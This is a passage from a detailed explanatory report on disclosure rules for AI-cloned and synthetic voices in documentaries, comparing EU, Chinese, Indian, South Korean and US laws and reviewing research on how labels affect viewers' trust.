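Consent doesn't change any of these answers. The interviewee can sign an agreement for C and the estate can license the voice in D, but neither can waive the label, because it is for the audience. A label doesn't replace consent either. The European Commission reminds deployers that data protection law still applies to living people, as do national laws that protect a person's voice.

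The filmmaker in D might argue that a clone the film openly announces isn't a deep fake, because it doesn't falsely appear to be authentic. That may be right, but it changes little in practice, because a clear and timely announcement is what Article 50 requires anyway.

Edit B is a closer call. Changing "last May" to "last August" alters the meaning of the sentence, so the provider can't treat it as standard editing. Whether B needs a label depends on what viewers are led to believe. The Commission says that changes to insignificant details may not turn a recording into a deep fake, and few viewers care whether a narrator recorded one phrase or typed it. But the Commission's radio example covers only edits that leave the words unchanged. B probably needs no label, because it affects viewers so little. Using the filmmaker's own voice isn't enough to avoid a label, as the podcast example shows.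 An entire English narration generated with the clone would need one.

Edit E involves as much synthetic speech, but in Spanish. The Commission gives no example of a dub. It exempts AI translations of text from marking, but that exemption doesn't cover the voice that reads them. The filmmaker's best argument is that content isn't a deep fake if its audience doesn't expect it to be authentic, as with most dubs. But a cloned voice may lead some viewers to think the filmmaker speaks Spanish, and a false impression among a foreseeable part of the audience may be enough to make the dub a deep fake. The case for a label would be weaker if the English narration remained audible underneath.

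On the Commission's interpretation, the stock voice in F could meet the Act's definition if it sounds natural and viewers take it for a human reader. The definition refers to "existing persons", and the Commission interprets "existing" to include people who "can plausibly exist". It also counts realistic AI-generated personas as persons. A stock voice could therefore qualify even though the service presents it as nobody in particular and it doesn't obviously resemble an existing person.

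The Commission exempts the voices of fictional characters when there is no deception about the narrator, but F has no fictional character, and a viewer who assumes that a human is reading is mistaken about the narrator. The filmmaker can still argue that nobody cares who reads a quotation. If the stock voice is a clone of a real person, as "Kyle Snow" allegedly was, the filmmaker also can't rely on the narrower meaning of "existing". A short on-screen label at the first quotation, such as "AI voice", would avoid the dispute.

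A film that contains C or D needs the icon anyway, so the doubts about B, E and F matter only if the filmmaker drops both.

### Objections to the rules

One complaint is that the details came too late, since the final guidelines appeared 13 days before the duties began. They were still a draft in late June, when Garina (2026) described the finished Code in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*. Companies could at least prepare from that draft. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, thinking mainly of chatbots, called it "a welcome attempt to bring clarity". The guidelines are clearer about some uses of voices than others. The podcast example resolves a question that many producers must have had, but anyone making a dub still has to reason by analogy.

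A more basic objection to the broad interpretation of "existing" is that Parliament and the member states wrote "existing persons", and a person who could plausibly exist is not an existing person. If a court read the words literally, stock voices would generally need no label. The Commission answers that the rule is meant to reduce deception, and that an invented but realistic person can deceive people just as well. This is a reasonable argument about what the law should cover, but it is less convincing as an interpretation of its wording, so a filmmaker in a dispute over F could contest the Commission's interpretation.

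The rules also leave out some edits that are as misleading as those they cover. Splicing in a real recording of the word "fifty" by hand falls outside Article 50 because no AI is involved, though TikTok would still want the edit labelled. The exception for private use leaves another gap, since a hobbyist's deep fake can spread much further than a professional's.

Other laws partly cover these cases. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lists measures that very large platforms can take against serious risks. One is to mark misleading audio and video prominently, whatever tools people used to make it. But the duty falls on the platform, which has some choice of measures. A platform can look for the provider's marks, which the hobbyist's deep fake should contain but the hand-made splice lacks.

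The Act treats text more leniently than speech, which editors may find the hardest part to accept. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article about politics without a label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. If the newspaper has a clone of its political correspondent's voice read the same article aloud, it must label the recording, even if an editor has checked it carefully.

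There is a good reason for the difference, at least for cloned voices. Readers rely on an article because they trust the people who checked it, and a careful review justifies that trust. Listeners who hear the correspondent's cloned voice also believe that the correspondent spoke the words, and an editor's review can't make that true. This reasoning doesn't explain why a stock voice reading the same article might also need a label.

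## What labelling laws in China, India, South Korea and the United States require

Outside the EU, the duty to label often falls on someone other than the filmmaker. China regulates voice services, platforms and uploaders. India mainly regulates platforms, and South Korea regulates AI companies. US states have separate laws for advertisers, large toolmakers and election material.

### China

China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration) and three other government bodies issued labelling Measures in March 2025, which took effect on September 1 that year (国家互联网信息办公室, *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知*, 2025). A company that offers speech generation must add a label people can notice and put hidden data in the file. Platforms must look for that data and show a notice beside the video. Anyone who uploads AI content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function.

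An older regulation, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), requires the service to put a noticeable label on synthetic voices, imitated voices and voice edits that significantly change someone's identity, if they might confuse the public. The imitated "fifty" in edit C and the stock voice in F both seem to fit. The uploader's duty to declare doesn't depend on confusion and has no minimum length, so, read literally, it covers a single word. It might even cover the noise removal in A if the tool generated new sound.

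*网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会, 2025), a compulsory national standard, sets the label's format. A spoken label must contain "AI", or the Chinese for it, and a word for "generated" or "synthesised", and it must be read at a normal pace of about 120 to 160 characters a minute. Even the shortest wording, "AI" plus a two-syllable Chinese word, would take 1.5 to 2 seconds, three to four times as long as the word "fifty".

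Under the Chinese standard, a service can label audio with a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI", instead of speech. The regulator calls this a low-cost option, and it works in any language. But a listener who doesn't know the code hears only four beeps, and the standard, unlike the EU's voluntary code, doesn't require anyone to teach the public what the sound means.

Video labels must be text, shown at an edge or corner of the opening picture for at least two seconds. The characters must be at least 5 percent as tall as the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels for a 1920 by 1080 picture. The standard doesn't require a spoken notice, so the label on edit D could mislead viewers about the photographs, as the EU icon could.

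The hidden data go in a metadata field called "AIGC", which records the service's name and a number for the content. Watermarks are optional. If a platform finds the field and it clearly identifies AI content, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the field is missing but the uploader has declared AI content, the platform tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI. A filmmaker who declares edit C but exports a file without the field would therefore get a weaker notice than the declaration justifies.

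When a service lets users download generated sound, the file must already contain a noticeable label. This is awkward for speech editing, because an editor cannot insert a word such as "fifty" into a sentence with a spoken label attached to it. Under the Measures, a user can ask for an unlabelled copy and accept responsibility for labelling the published work, and the service must keep records of the request for at least six months. The Measures forbid malicious removal of a label, so a filmmaker should ask for an unlabelled copy instead of trimming the label off.

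There is no general exemption for documentaries. In its answers to questions about the Measures, the regulator says only that separate rules for news, film production and the arts take priority where they exist. The Measures set no fines of their own and refer to the penalties in other laws.

In May 2026 the regulator added a step for short videos. According to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026), uploaders must choose one category before publishing, such as "AI-generated content", "marketing information" or "personal opinions". An excerpt from the documentary that contains edit C and promotes the film fits two of these. A sixth option, "no label required", is for recordings of real life and doesn't appear on the video's page. A documentary maker might choose it in good faith, forgetting the synthetic word.

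China enforces its rules far more visibly than the other three countries. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the regulator summoned the operators of three ByteDance products in April 2026 over ineffective AI labels. One was CapCut, a video editor known in China as Jianying, which a filmmaker might use for these edits. Local authorities ordered the companies to fix the problems and penalised the staff responsible. China has also removed many accounts over missing labels, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).

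Other totals combine labelling violations with different offences. By September, a campaign against AI misuse had led to action against more than 49,000 accounts, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The published examples include accounts that used face and voice swaps to impersonate public figures for marketing. None of the figures shows how many people faced action over an edited voice, and none of the published cases resembles a one-word change in an interview.

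### India

An amendment to India's IT Rules, which govern online platforms, took effect on February 20, 2026. It covers "synthetically generated information". The law firm Freshfields quotes the definition, which includes audio artificially created or altered so that it seems real and portrays a person or event in a way people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. The definition covers voice cloning but not AI-written text.

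Services that let people make or share such material must label it prominently. For audio, the notice must come before the content, according to IndiaLaw's *IT Rules 2026 Corporate Playbook*. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer.

The government's October 2025 draft was more exact. It would have required a visual label to cover at least 10 percent of the display, such as a full-width band 108 pixels high on a 1920 by 1080 picture. An audio notice had to come "during the initial ten percent" of the recording. It was unclear whether the notice had to fill that time or only occur within it, so an hour-long podcast might have opened with six minutes of disclaimer or had no notice until almost six minutes in. After technology companies objected, the government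 dropped both percentages and required prominence instead. This gives filmmakers more freedom, but they can't measure whether a label is big enough.

The rules exempt routine, good-faith editing, and Bar and Bench also lists transcription, translation and accessibility work as exempt. Noise removal like edit A qualifies if it doesn't change the meaning, but edit C doesn't qualify because it changes the number. The translation exemption may not cover edit E, because it applies only to work that doesn't generate or alter a material part of the content, and the dub generates a whole new speech track.

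In India, Edit C might be blocked even if it is labelled. The rules require services to block some synthetic content, including material that misrepresents a person's voice or statement in a way likely to deceive. IndiaLaw describes the ban as applying "with or without the person's involvement", which suggests that the interviewee's agreement would not be enough. The filmmaker could reasonably argue that a clear notice prevents the deception, so the ban does not apply, but a platform has little incentive to rely on that argument for somebody else's film.

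The rules set no separate fine for a missing label. A platform that ignores them risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, but it learns the consequences only if someone sues over a video and a court finds that the immunity no longer applies. Platforms also have much less time to obey official removal orders. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) reports that the deadlines for removing content fell from between 24 and 36 hours to two or three hours. A platform will therefore probably take down a doubtful video before considering the filmmaker's explanation.

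### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and its labelling duties apply to businesses that offer AI products or services to others. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is only a user and has no labelling duty. A film company that uses AI in production is generally a user too, and a streaming service that only shows the film isn't covered either. The filmmaker would become an AI business only by offering viewers an AI service, such as a web page where the cloned voice from edit D reads out whatever they type.

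If a covered voice service lets users download synthetic speech that is hard to tell from a real recording, the file must begin with an audible notice. A realistic AI video must carry a notice throughout, such as a logo, although artistic works can use a less intrusive one. For other downloads, a service can use metadata or a watermark but must still tell the user once in text or speech. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports complaints that this extra notice makes invisible marks practically useless. By September, 212 of the 461 online questions to the government's help desk were about the transparency duties.

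In edit C, the voice service would supply "fifty" with a spoken notice in front, and the filmmaker would cut the notice to fit the word into the sentence, so viewers would never hear it. The uploader would then have to declare the edit in China, but nobody would have to in Korea. Shin & Kim point out that the Korean Act provides no way to penalise anyone other than an AI business for removing a mark. Korea's approach spares small creators a good deal of legal work, but it protects audiences only when they receive the AI company's output directly.

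South Korea's highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to 문 (2026), *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?*. The government is generally not collecting fines yet. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period of at least one year, with exceptions for serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations.

South Korean lawmakers have proposed changes to the AI Basic Act. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes a bill that would exempt simple editing help, such as colour correction, from labelling. Another bill would make developers responsible for machine-readable marks and service companies responsible for notices people can perceive. Neither bill would require an ordinary filmmaker to label a voice edit.

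### US state laws

Since June 9, 2026, New York has required anyone who produces an advertisement to disclose conspicuously that it contains a synthetic performer, if they know that it does. A synthetic performer is a digital creation that seems to be a human giving a visual or audiovisual performance but isn't recognisable as any identifiable performer. This definition covers an invented presenter but not a replica of a real actor, which falls under the laws on consent. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

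The New York law exempts audio advertisements and AI used only to translate a human performer's words. It also exempts promotion for films and other expressive works if the synthetic performer appears in the same way in the work itself. The documentary isn't an advertisement, so neither C nor F needs a label under this law, and the trailer is probably exempt too. If the filmmaker used the stock voice from F in a video selling camera courses, the need for a label would depend on whether a voice without a visible body gives an "audiovisual" performance.

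California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. A later law, AB 853, delayed its start from January 2026 to August 2, 2026. The company must put hidden data in the images, video and audio that its system makes, and offer a free tool to detect such content. It must also offer users a visible or audible label, which a filmmaker can decline. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. AB 853 also requires large platforms to show users the origin data in files, starting on January 1, 2027.

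More than half of US states have laws on deepfakes in elections. California's AB 2839 is the most instructive for voices because Christopher Kohls, who challenged it, had made a parody campaign advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. The law restricted deceptive election material and allowed parody only with a label in letters as large as the largest other text in the video, which would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law but left in place the requirement that audio-only material carry a spoken notice at the start, at the end and at least every two minutes in between. He ruled the law unconstitutional in August 2025. He also struck down a companion law that required platforms to remove or label deceptive election material, because it conflicted with the federal statute that protects platforms from liability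 for users' posts.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on them. On December 11, 2025, the same day New York's governor signed the synthetic performer law, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. The order can't repeal state laws by itself, so advertisers and toolmakers still have to follow them unless Congress, a court or an authorized agency blocks or overrides them.

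### Can a government make a filmmaker add a label?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors how much of the money they collected had reached charities. The Court held that forcing people to state facts burdens speech just as forcing them to state opinions does. It suggested that the state could publish the figures itself.

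A filmmaker can make the same argument about an AI label. The state would be adding a sentence to a documentary and deciding that this production method, out of hundreds, matters enough to interrupt the film. The label may also make viewers doubt things that are true. A law that covers only AI looks arbitrary, because it doesn't require a label for a "fifty" that an editor spliced in by hand.

Courts give governments more freedom to require disclosures in advertising. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't too burdensome. New York's law was evidently written to meet this standard. A documentary is not an advertisement, even if it earns money, so a court would probably demand a much stronger justification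 for requiring a label on one. In both settings, courts consider how burdensome the disclosure is. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court objected that a clinic's two-word billboard would need a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. A spoken disclaimer several times as long as the synthetic "fifty" has a similar problem.

The best reply is that people can't answer false speech with true speech, the usual alternative to compelled disclosure, when nobody can detect the falsehood. Harris could respond to a parody, and most viewers would get the joke. Viewers of edit C have no reason to suspect the number, and perhaps only the filmmaker and the interviewee know it was changed. In *Riley*, the Court suggested that a state could publish the information itself, but here the state doesn't have it.

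This reply supports a narrower duty than most labelling laws impose. Publishers would have to disclose that a real person never said the words viewers hear, whatever tool produced them. The reply gives little support to a general "AI" notice on a film with a stock narrator, since few viewers base beliefs on who reads a quotation. California's requirement for hidden data is probably easier to defend than either of these, because it regulates the toolmaker's product and doesn't change what viewers see or hear. A US law that required labels on every AI edit in a documentary would probably fail.

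### The same film in different countries

Edits C and F lead to different answers depending on where the audience is.

| Place | C: "fifteen" to "fifty" | F: stock voice |
|---|---|---|
| China | The filmmaker declares it and the platform adds a notice | The same |
| India | A label is needed, and the platform may have to block the edit anyway | Probably needs a label, if listeners would take the voice for a person's |
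| South Korea | No duty for the filmmaker | No duty for the filmmaker |
| New York | No label, because the film isn't an advertisement | No label, for the same reason |
| California | Hidden data from a large voice service; a visible label is optional | The same |

In the EU, C needs a label and F arguably does too. A filmmaker in Seoul could therefore release the documentary at home without a label but break EU law by posting the same file for viewers in Paris.

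Filmmakers can legally make a separate version for each country, and many platforms let them restrict a video by region. But viewers repost files, so an unlabelled version can end up where a label is compulsory. Making one international version that meets the strictest rules the film is likely to face is usually less work. The on-screen notice needs its own text for China, because "AI" alone doesn't satisfy the standard there. The filmmaker still has to answer each platform's upload question separately.

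Hidden data don't transfer between countries as easily. A file with C2PA metadata from European or American software may lack the "AIGC" field that a Chinese platform looks for, so the filmmaker shouldn't expect the platform to recognise the metadata. *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling*, by the law professor Li (2026), argues for such cooperation. Until countries and platforms cooperate, the filmmaker should leave existing metadata in place and declare the edit by hand.

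Edit C isn't safe everywhere even with a label, because Indian platforms may have to block it anyway. For a worldwide audience, it is safer to keep the original "fifteen" and correct it with a caption. Edit F is easier to keep, since a short notice at the first quotation is simple to add. Hiring a human reader instead would avoid the question of labelling in every country.

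## Wording and placing the label

Labelling laws mostly determine whether a film needs a notice and how prominent it must be. They leave much of the wording to the filmmaker, and a poorly worded label can mislead viewers. If "AI" appears over an interview in which only one word is synthetic, a viewer may think that software generated the interviewee's face or that the interview never happened. Most experiments on labels use pictures, text or faked confessions, so they give only indirect evidence about labelling voices in a documentary.

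### Where the notice goes

A filmmaker can tell viewers about a voice edit in five main ways. These differ most when someone posts an excerpt elsewhere, such as 20 seconds from the middle of the letter in edit D.

| Form of notice | What it gives the film's own audience | What it gives someone who sees only the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the video's description | Room for every detail, for the few who open it | Nothing |
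| On-screen notice during the edit | The fact at the moment it matters | The same, if the notice stays up throughout and nobody crops it out |
| Spoken notice before the edit | The fact, even for people who aren't watching the screen | Nothing, if the clip starts after it |
| End credits | A record of who did what, after the scene has made its impression | Nothing |
| A voice that sounds artificial throughout | A constant reminder that the voice is synthetic, with no explanation | The same reminder |

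For the letter, the on-screen notice is the best single choice, provided it stays up for the whole reading. Cropping a widescreen film to fill an upright phone keeps only the middle 32 percent of its width and cuts off a label in the corner, so the lower middle of the picture is safer. A platform's own label usually sits outside the picture and is as easy to lose as the description.

People who only listen miss the caption. *Signals of Provenance* (2025), which examines how sighted and blind people deal with AI labels, recommends giving the same notice in text and speech. In edit D, a spoken sentence before the letter would reach listeners, and the caption would stay with most clips.

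### "Made with AI" or what was changed

The shortest label is "made with AI". It is true of all six edits if the noise-removal tool in A is generative, but it leaves viewers to guess how much of the film it covers, and they tend to overestimate. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels made people trust headlines less, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The participants assumed that AI had written the whole text.

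In *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), a small preliminary study with two creators and four viewers, a producer of finance posts had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout. The producer had never disclosed this, partly from fear that people would see an AI label, assume the entire post was generated and scroll past. Meta faced a similar complaint when users objected that its "Made with AI" label had wrongly flagged their images. It changed the wording to "AI info", which is harder to call false because it is vaguer.

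Epstein and colleagues, whose study Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise, found that people correctly connected "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with AI, but took "deepfake" and plain "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. A filmmaker who has to label a deep fake under EU law should therefore avoid the word "deepfake" in the on-screen label. Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs that varied in tone, colour, icon, position and amount of detail. All ten made people think AI had generated or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others.

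A specific notice identifies the part that changed. LeeYouk built a prototype in which creators mark the altered region of a picture and explain why they altered it, then tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers on images about a war. The creators said it let them describe their decisions precisely, and the viewers said they became more aware of partial edits. But viewers who approved of a disclosure didn't consistently trust the picture. If that finding holds, it is reassuring, because a frank label shouldn't make a doubtful picture more believable. The study is small, however, relies on self-reports and covers only images.

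A notice for a voice edit should at least say "AI voice" instead of "AI". This matters most when the pictures are real, as in the letter scene. If the words are a dead person's, the notice should also say where they came from. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) examined 93 systems that imitate dead people and found that 34 clearly labelled the content as synthetic, while only four made clear which sources the words were based on. Viewers who hear a clone of the letter writer's voice need to know that the voice is synthetic but the writer really wrote the letter, because "AI voice" alone could lead them to think that software had composed it.

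*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) had 40 people read news stories with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed disclosure. People checked sources more often with either disclosure, and most often with the detailed one. A study of 40 people reading text is weak evidence about film, but the result fits the sensible practice of putting one line on screen and the rest in the description.

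### Does a label make people doubt true things?

The best recent test of how labels affect belief is a survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in which 1,354 people in the US and the EU said whether they believed the claim in each of 24 posts that looked like social media news. Half of the claims were true and half were false, and each half included some posts with AI-generated pictures and some with pictures made by people. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture, and a third saw the same label applied with some mistakes.

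As intended, the labels helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI pictures, but only slightly. People correctly rejected 84.9 percent of these claims when the picture had a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't. Labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled human-made ones. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The difference was 0.05 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in one person but might matter to a platform with a billion users.

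The participants seem to have treated the label as a judgment of the claim, though it described only the picture. Labels on text can have the same effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults thought an article was less accurate when it had an AI label, although the label had little other effect. Some earlier experiments on text found no significant effect on credibility.

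Researchers call the extra credibility of unlabelled items the implied truth effect. They first found it with fact-checking warnings, where people assumed that a story without a warning had passed a check. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy. However, Altay and Gilardi looked for the effect with AI labels on headlines and didn't find it.

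This effect is partly welcome in a documentary. If the letter carries a label and the interviews don't, viewers will conclude that the interviews are genuine. The filmmaker therefore has a duty to label consistently, so that this conclusion is correct. A film that labels the letter but leaves a synthetic "fifty" unlabelled in an interview is probably worse than a film with no labels, because the label on the letter makes viewers more likely to believe the synthetic word is real. For the same reason, an opening card shouldn't say that the film labels all synthetic speech if edit B is disclosed only in the credits.

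### Viewers who know a video is fake

Even a label that viewers notice and believe may not stop them from relying on what they heard. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made videos of fake confessions and showed them to 673 people in three experiments. In the first two experiments, a fictional official seems to admit on a hidden camera that he took a bribe. Before watching, some participants read a warning that this video had been identified as a deepfake, some read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and some read no warning. A comparison group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

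Participants then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). These are the averages from the second experiment, which had 34 to 48 people in each group.

| What people saw | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real confession by an actor | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | | |

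The specific warning removed about three-fifths of the fake confession's influence. In the first experiment, warned viewers rated the official's guilt nearly one standard deviation higher than people who couldn't hear the confession. Of the 52 warned viewers who agreed that the video was fake, 28 still cited it as a reason to think him guilty. A third experiment, with a vegan influencer who seems to admit eating meat, gave similar results. With the warning, 56 percent of viewers believed the confession because of the video, down from 87.5 percent without it.

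One reason for caution is that the official is fictional in any case. Some participants may have judged him as they would the villain in a crime drama, who is guilty in the story even though an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) used much larger samples, with 1,250 British participants in each of two experiments. In the video, a synthetic witness accused a local politician of a hit-and-run. The warning reduced belief in his guilt. It explained about 13 percent of the remaining variation in people's answers in the first experiment and 6 percent in the second. Warned viewers still blamed him much more than people who had read only a summary of the crash.

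Both teams used much harsher warnings than a documentary label. Spearing and colleagues told viewers that "the content is likely to be false", which would be untrue of the letter in D and of the corrected figure in C. A notice reading only "AI voice" may therefore cause less doubt, but it may also do less to stop viewers relying on the performance. In D, viewers could read the caption, accept it and still come away thinking the writer sounded lonely. In C, they could read that the interviewee never said "fifty" and later remember the interviewee as a source for the number.

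The generic warning didn't make people more likely to think the fake confession was fake, but it lowered their belief in the real one by 0.6 standard deviations. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic warnings. An opening card that says "some voices in this film are AI-generated" is close to one, because viewers would have to wonder about every interviewee, so the card should name the scenes that use those voices.

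### The evidence from sound

Viewers can't be expected to work out which words are synthetic. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) played 20 clips to 47 Americans and asked them to mark any parts that sounded artificial. Five clips were real, five were fully synthetic and ten mixed the two. Listeners marked only 8 percent of the speech in the fully synthetic clips. In the mixed clips, where they had real speech to compare, they marked 29 percent of the synthetic parts.

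Half of the time, at random, the page also showed the sentence "This originates from a verified source". Its measured effect on how much synthetic speech people found was about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance. But this label was reassuring, and the listeners already knew they were looking for fakes. The experiment gives good reason to tell audiences about an edit they won't hear, and very little guidance on how to word the notice.

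The closest evidence on narration is an exploratory side result from Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, in which a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. People who had read the deepfake warning rated the voiceover as less reliable too, although the warning concerned the video as a whole and nobody told them that the voiceover was also synthetic. This suggests that a badly worded label on one interview could make viewers trust the narration around it somewhat less, which is another reason for a label to state exactly what it applies to.

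### Does honesty cost the filmmaker?

Disclosing AI use often reduces trust, at least a little. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises work by Schilke and Reimann, who ran 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 people. Participants trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, because the work seemed less legitimate. This held whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and whether or not participants already suspected AI use.

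A label may reduce trust more when a documentary combines real interviews with a cloned voice. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and said that AI had written some of them. Attributing profiles to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

These experiments don't show that filmmakers keep more trust by hiding an edit, because they only measure the effect of disclosing one and not the effect of being caught hiding it. People were still asking Neville about the hidden edit in *Roadrunner* five years later. Viewers are also right to lose some trust when an edit is disclosed. If the label makes them rely less on the writer's tone in the letter than they otherwise would, their judgment becomes more accurate.

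Some reasons for an edit seem to soften the reaction. In a study LeeYouk describes, Li and Lu found that people responded better to AI-generated news pictures when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. Even so, they trusted the publisher less than if it had used photographs. For the letter, "never recorded it" gives a reason in three words.

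### The Archival Producers Alliance and visual cues

The Archival Producers Alliance's founding letter, *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines*, complained that filmmakers were using AI-generated historical voices without disclosing them. The Alliance's 2024 guide, the best-known standard for documentaries, doesn't prescribe one label. PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries* lists several ways to alert the audience, including captions low in the frame, watermarks, narration and an announcement at the start of the programme.

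Rachel Antell, one of the group's directors, told Howzell in *Archival Producers Alliance* that filmmakers were never going to be excited about putting a "generated by AI" watermark over their pictures. The guide therefore also suggests subtler cues borrowed from re-enactments, which directors often mark with a colour filter, a special frame or a different picture shape.

These cues work only for viewers who already know, for example, that a sepia frame means "synthetic." They suit voices even less, because tinting the photographs during the letter would cast doubt on real images. Antell herself asks how anyone can know what terms such as "generative AI" mean to audiences.

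In the guide's defence, audiences did learn to recognise re-enactments, and a filmmaker can explain a cue once and then rely on it. The guide also treats cues as one option among several, and directors are more likely to disclose at all if they can keep the film's style. A sensible compromise is to use words for the first synthetic reading and a consistent typeface or frame for later ones. The filmmaker in D has only one letter to label, so might as well use words.

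The group also recommends that productions keep a cue sheet, like the one they keep for music, that lists every AI element with the tool and inputs used. This is harder to object to than its other recommendation. Squire notes that the sheet helps when a production applies for errors and omissions insurance, which covers legal claims over a film's content. The sheet also records small repairs without labeling them on screen.

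### Partnership on AI and degrees of prominence

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, media organisations and civil society groups, separates direct disclosure, which people can notice, from indirect disclosure, which software reads. Its *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) recommends prominent labels for high-risk content and subtle indicators for the rest. *From Principles to Practices* (2024), which draws lessons from 11 cases, argues that even artistic works should include disclosure by default, in a way that preserves the work.

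Partnership on AI's *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice* supports a standard icon that leads to further information, with some freedom over how prominent it is and how much detail it offers. It also warns of label blindness, in which people stop noticing labels they see everywhere.

If a label's prominence depends on the edit's risk, the person with the most to lose from a prominent label decides whether the edit needs one. Neville, for example, would presumably have called his three lines low-risk. An icon that links to an explanation helps only people who follow it, and on Instagram only a handful do so per 100,000 views, according to Meta's own figures.

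Without grading, every label would have equal force, which would cause the blindness to labels that Partnership on AI wants to avoid. The grading needs a test that a third party could apply, and "what depends on believing it?" is a reasonable one. It puts C and D above B whatever the filmmaker would prefer. The essential fact should appear beside the icon in plain words. *Signals of Provenance* proposes three levels: "AI-generated", then a sentence saying that the content includes an AI-generated voice and naming the tool, then a full log. For a film, the middle level belongs on screen without the name of the tool, which hardly any viewer needs.

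### A voice that sounds like a robot

One proposal would make captions unnecessary by changing the sound of the voice itself. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier suggest that every talking AI should use a ring modulator, a studio effect that multiplies a voice by a steady low tone. This splits each frequency in the voice into one slightly higher and one slightly lower, which gives the speech a metallic flutter. The BBC used the effect at around 30 hertz for the Daleks in *Doctor Who* in the 1960s. Raghavan and Schneier propose a standard tone between 30 and 80 hertz, at a strength of at least 20 percent.

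The proposed signal is meant to work in any language and on a snippet as short as a second, which no caption or spoken disclaimer can do. It would remain in every clip, crop and podcast version of the letter. It is also simple to implement, since the demonstration needed only 50 lines of code.

Many people first object that fraudsters won't use the flutter. Raghavan and Schneier agree, but reply that it would still be useful because most synthetic speech comes from large companies that could adopt a standard. That seems right, although listeners might start to trust any voice without the flutter, which is another example of the implied truth effect.

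People who listened to the samples raised a more serious objection. Several readers of Schneier's blog said the voices sounded like a bad phone connection or an over-compressed audiobook, not like robots. One with slight hearing loss found the strongest version almost too garbled to follow. In a documentary, poor sound often suggests a real archive recording, which is the opposite of what the proposal intends. A fluttering "fifty" in an interview would pass for a fault on the tape, and a fluttering letter might seem like a genuine old recording. Raghavan and Schneier reply that industry would test the settings and people would catch on quickly. That could happen with voice assistants, which people hear every day, but it is less likely with a letter they hear once.

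Requiring the modulator would also be cruel to people who speak through a clone of a voice they have lost. Jennifer Wexton, for example, would have had to address Congress in a robotic voice. The proposal makes most sense for its original purpose of letting people know during a conversation whether they are talking to a machine.

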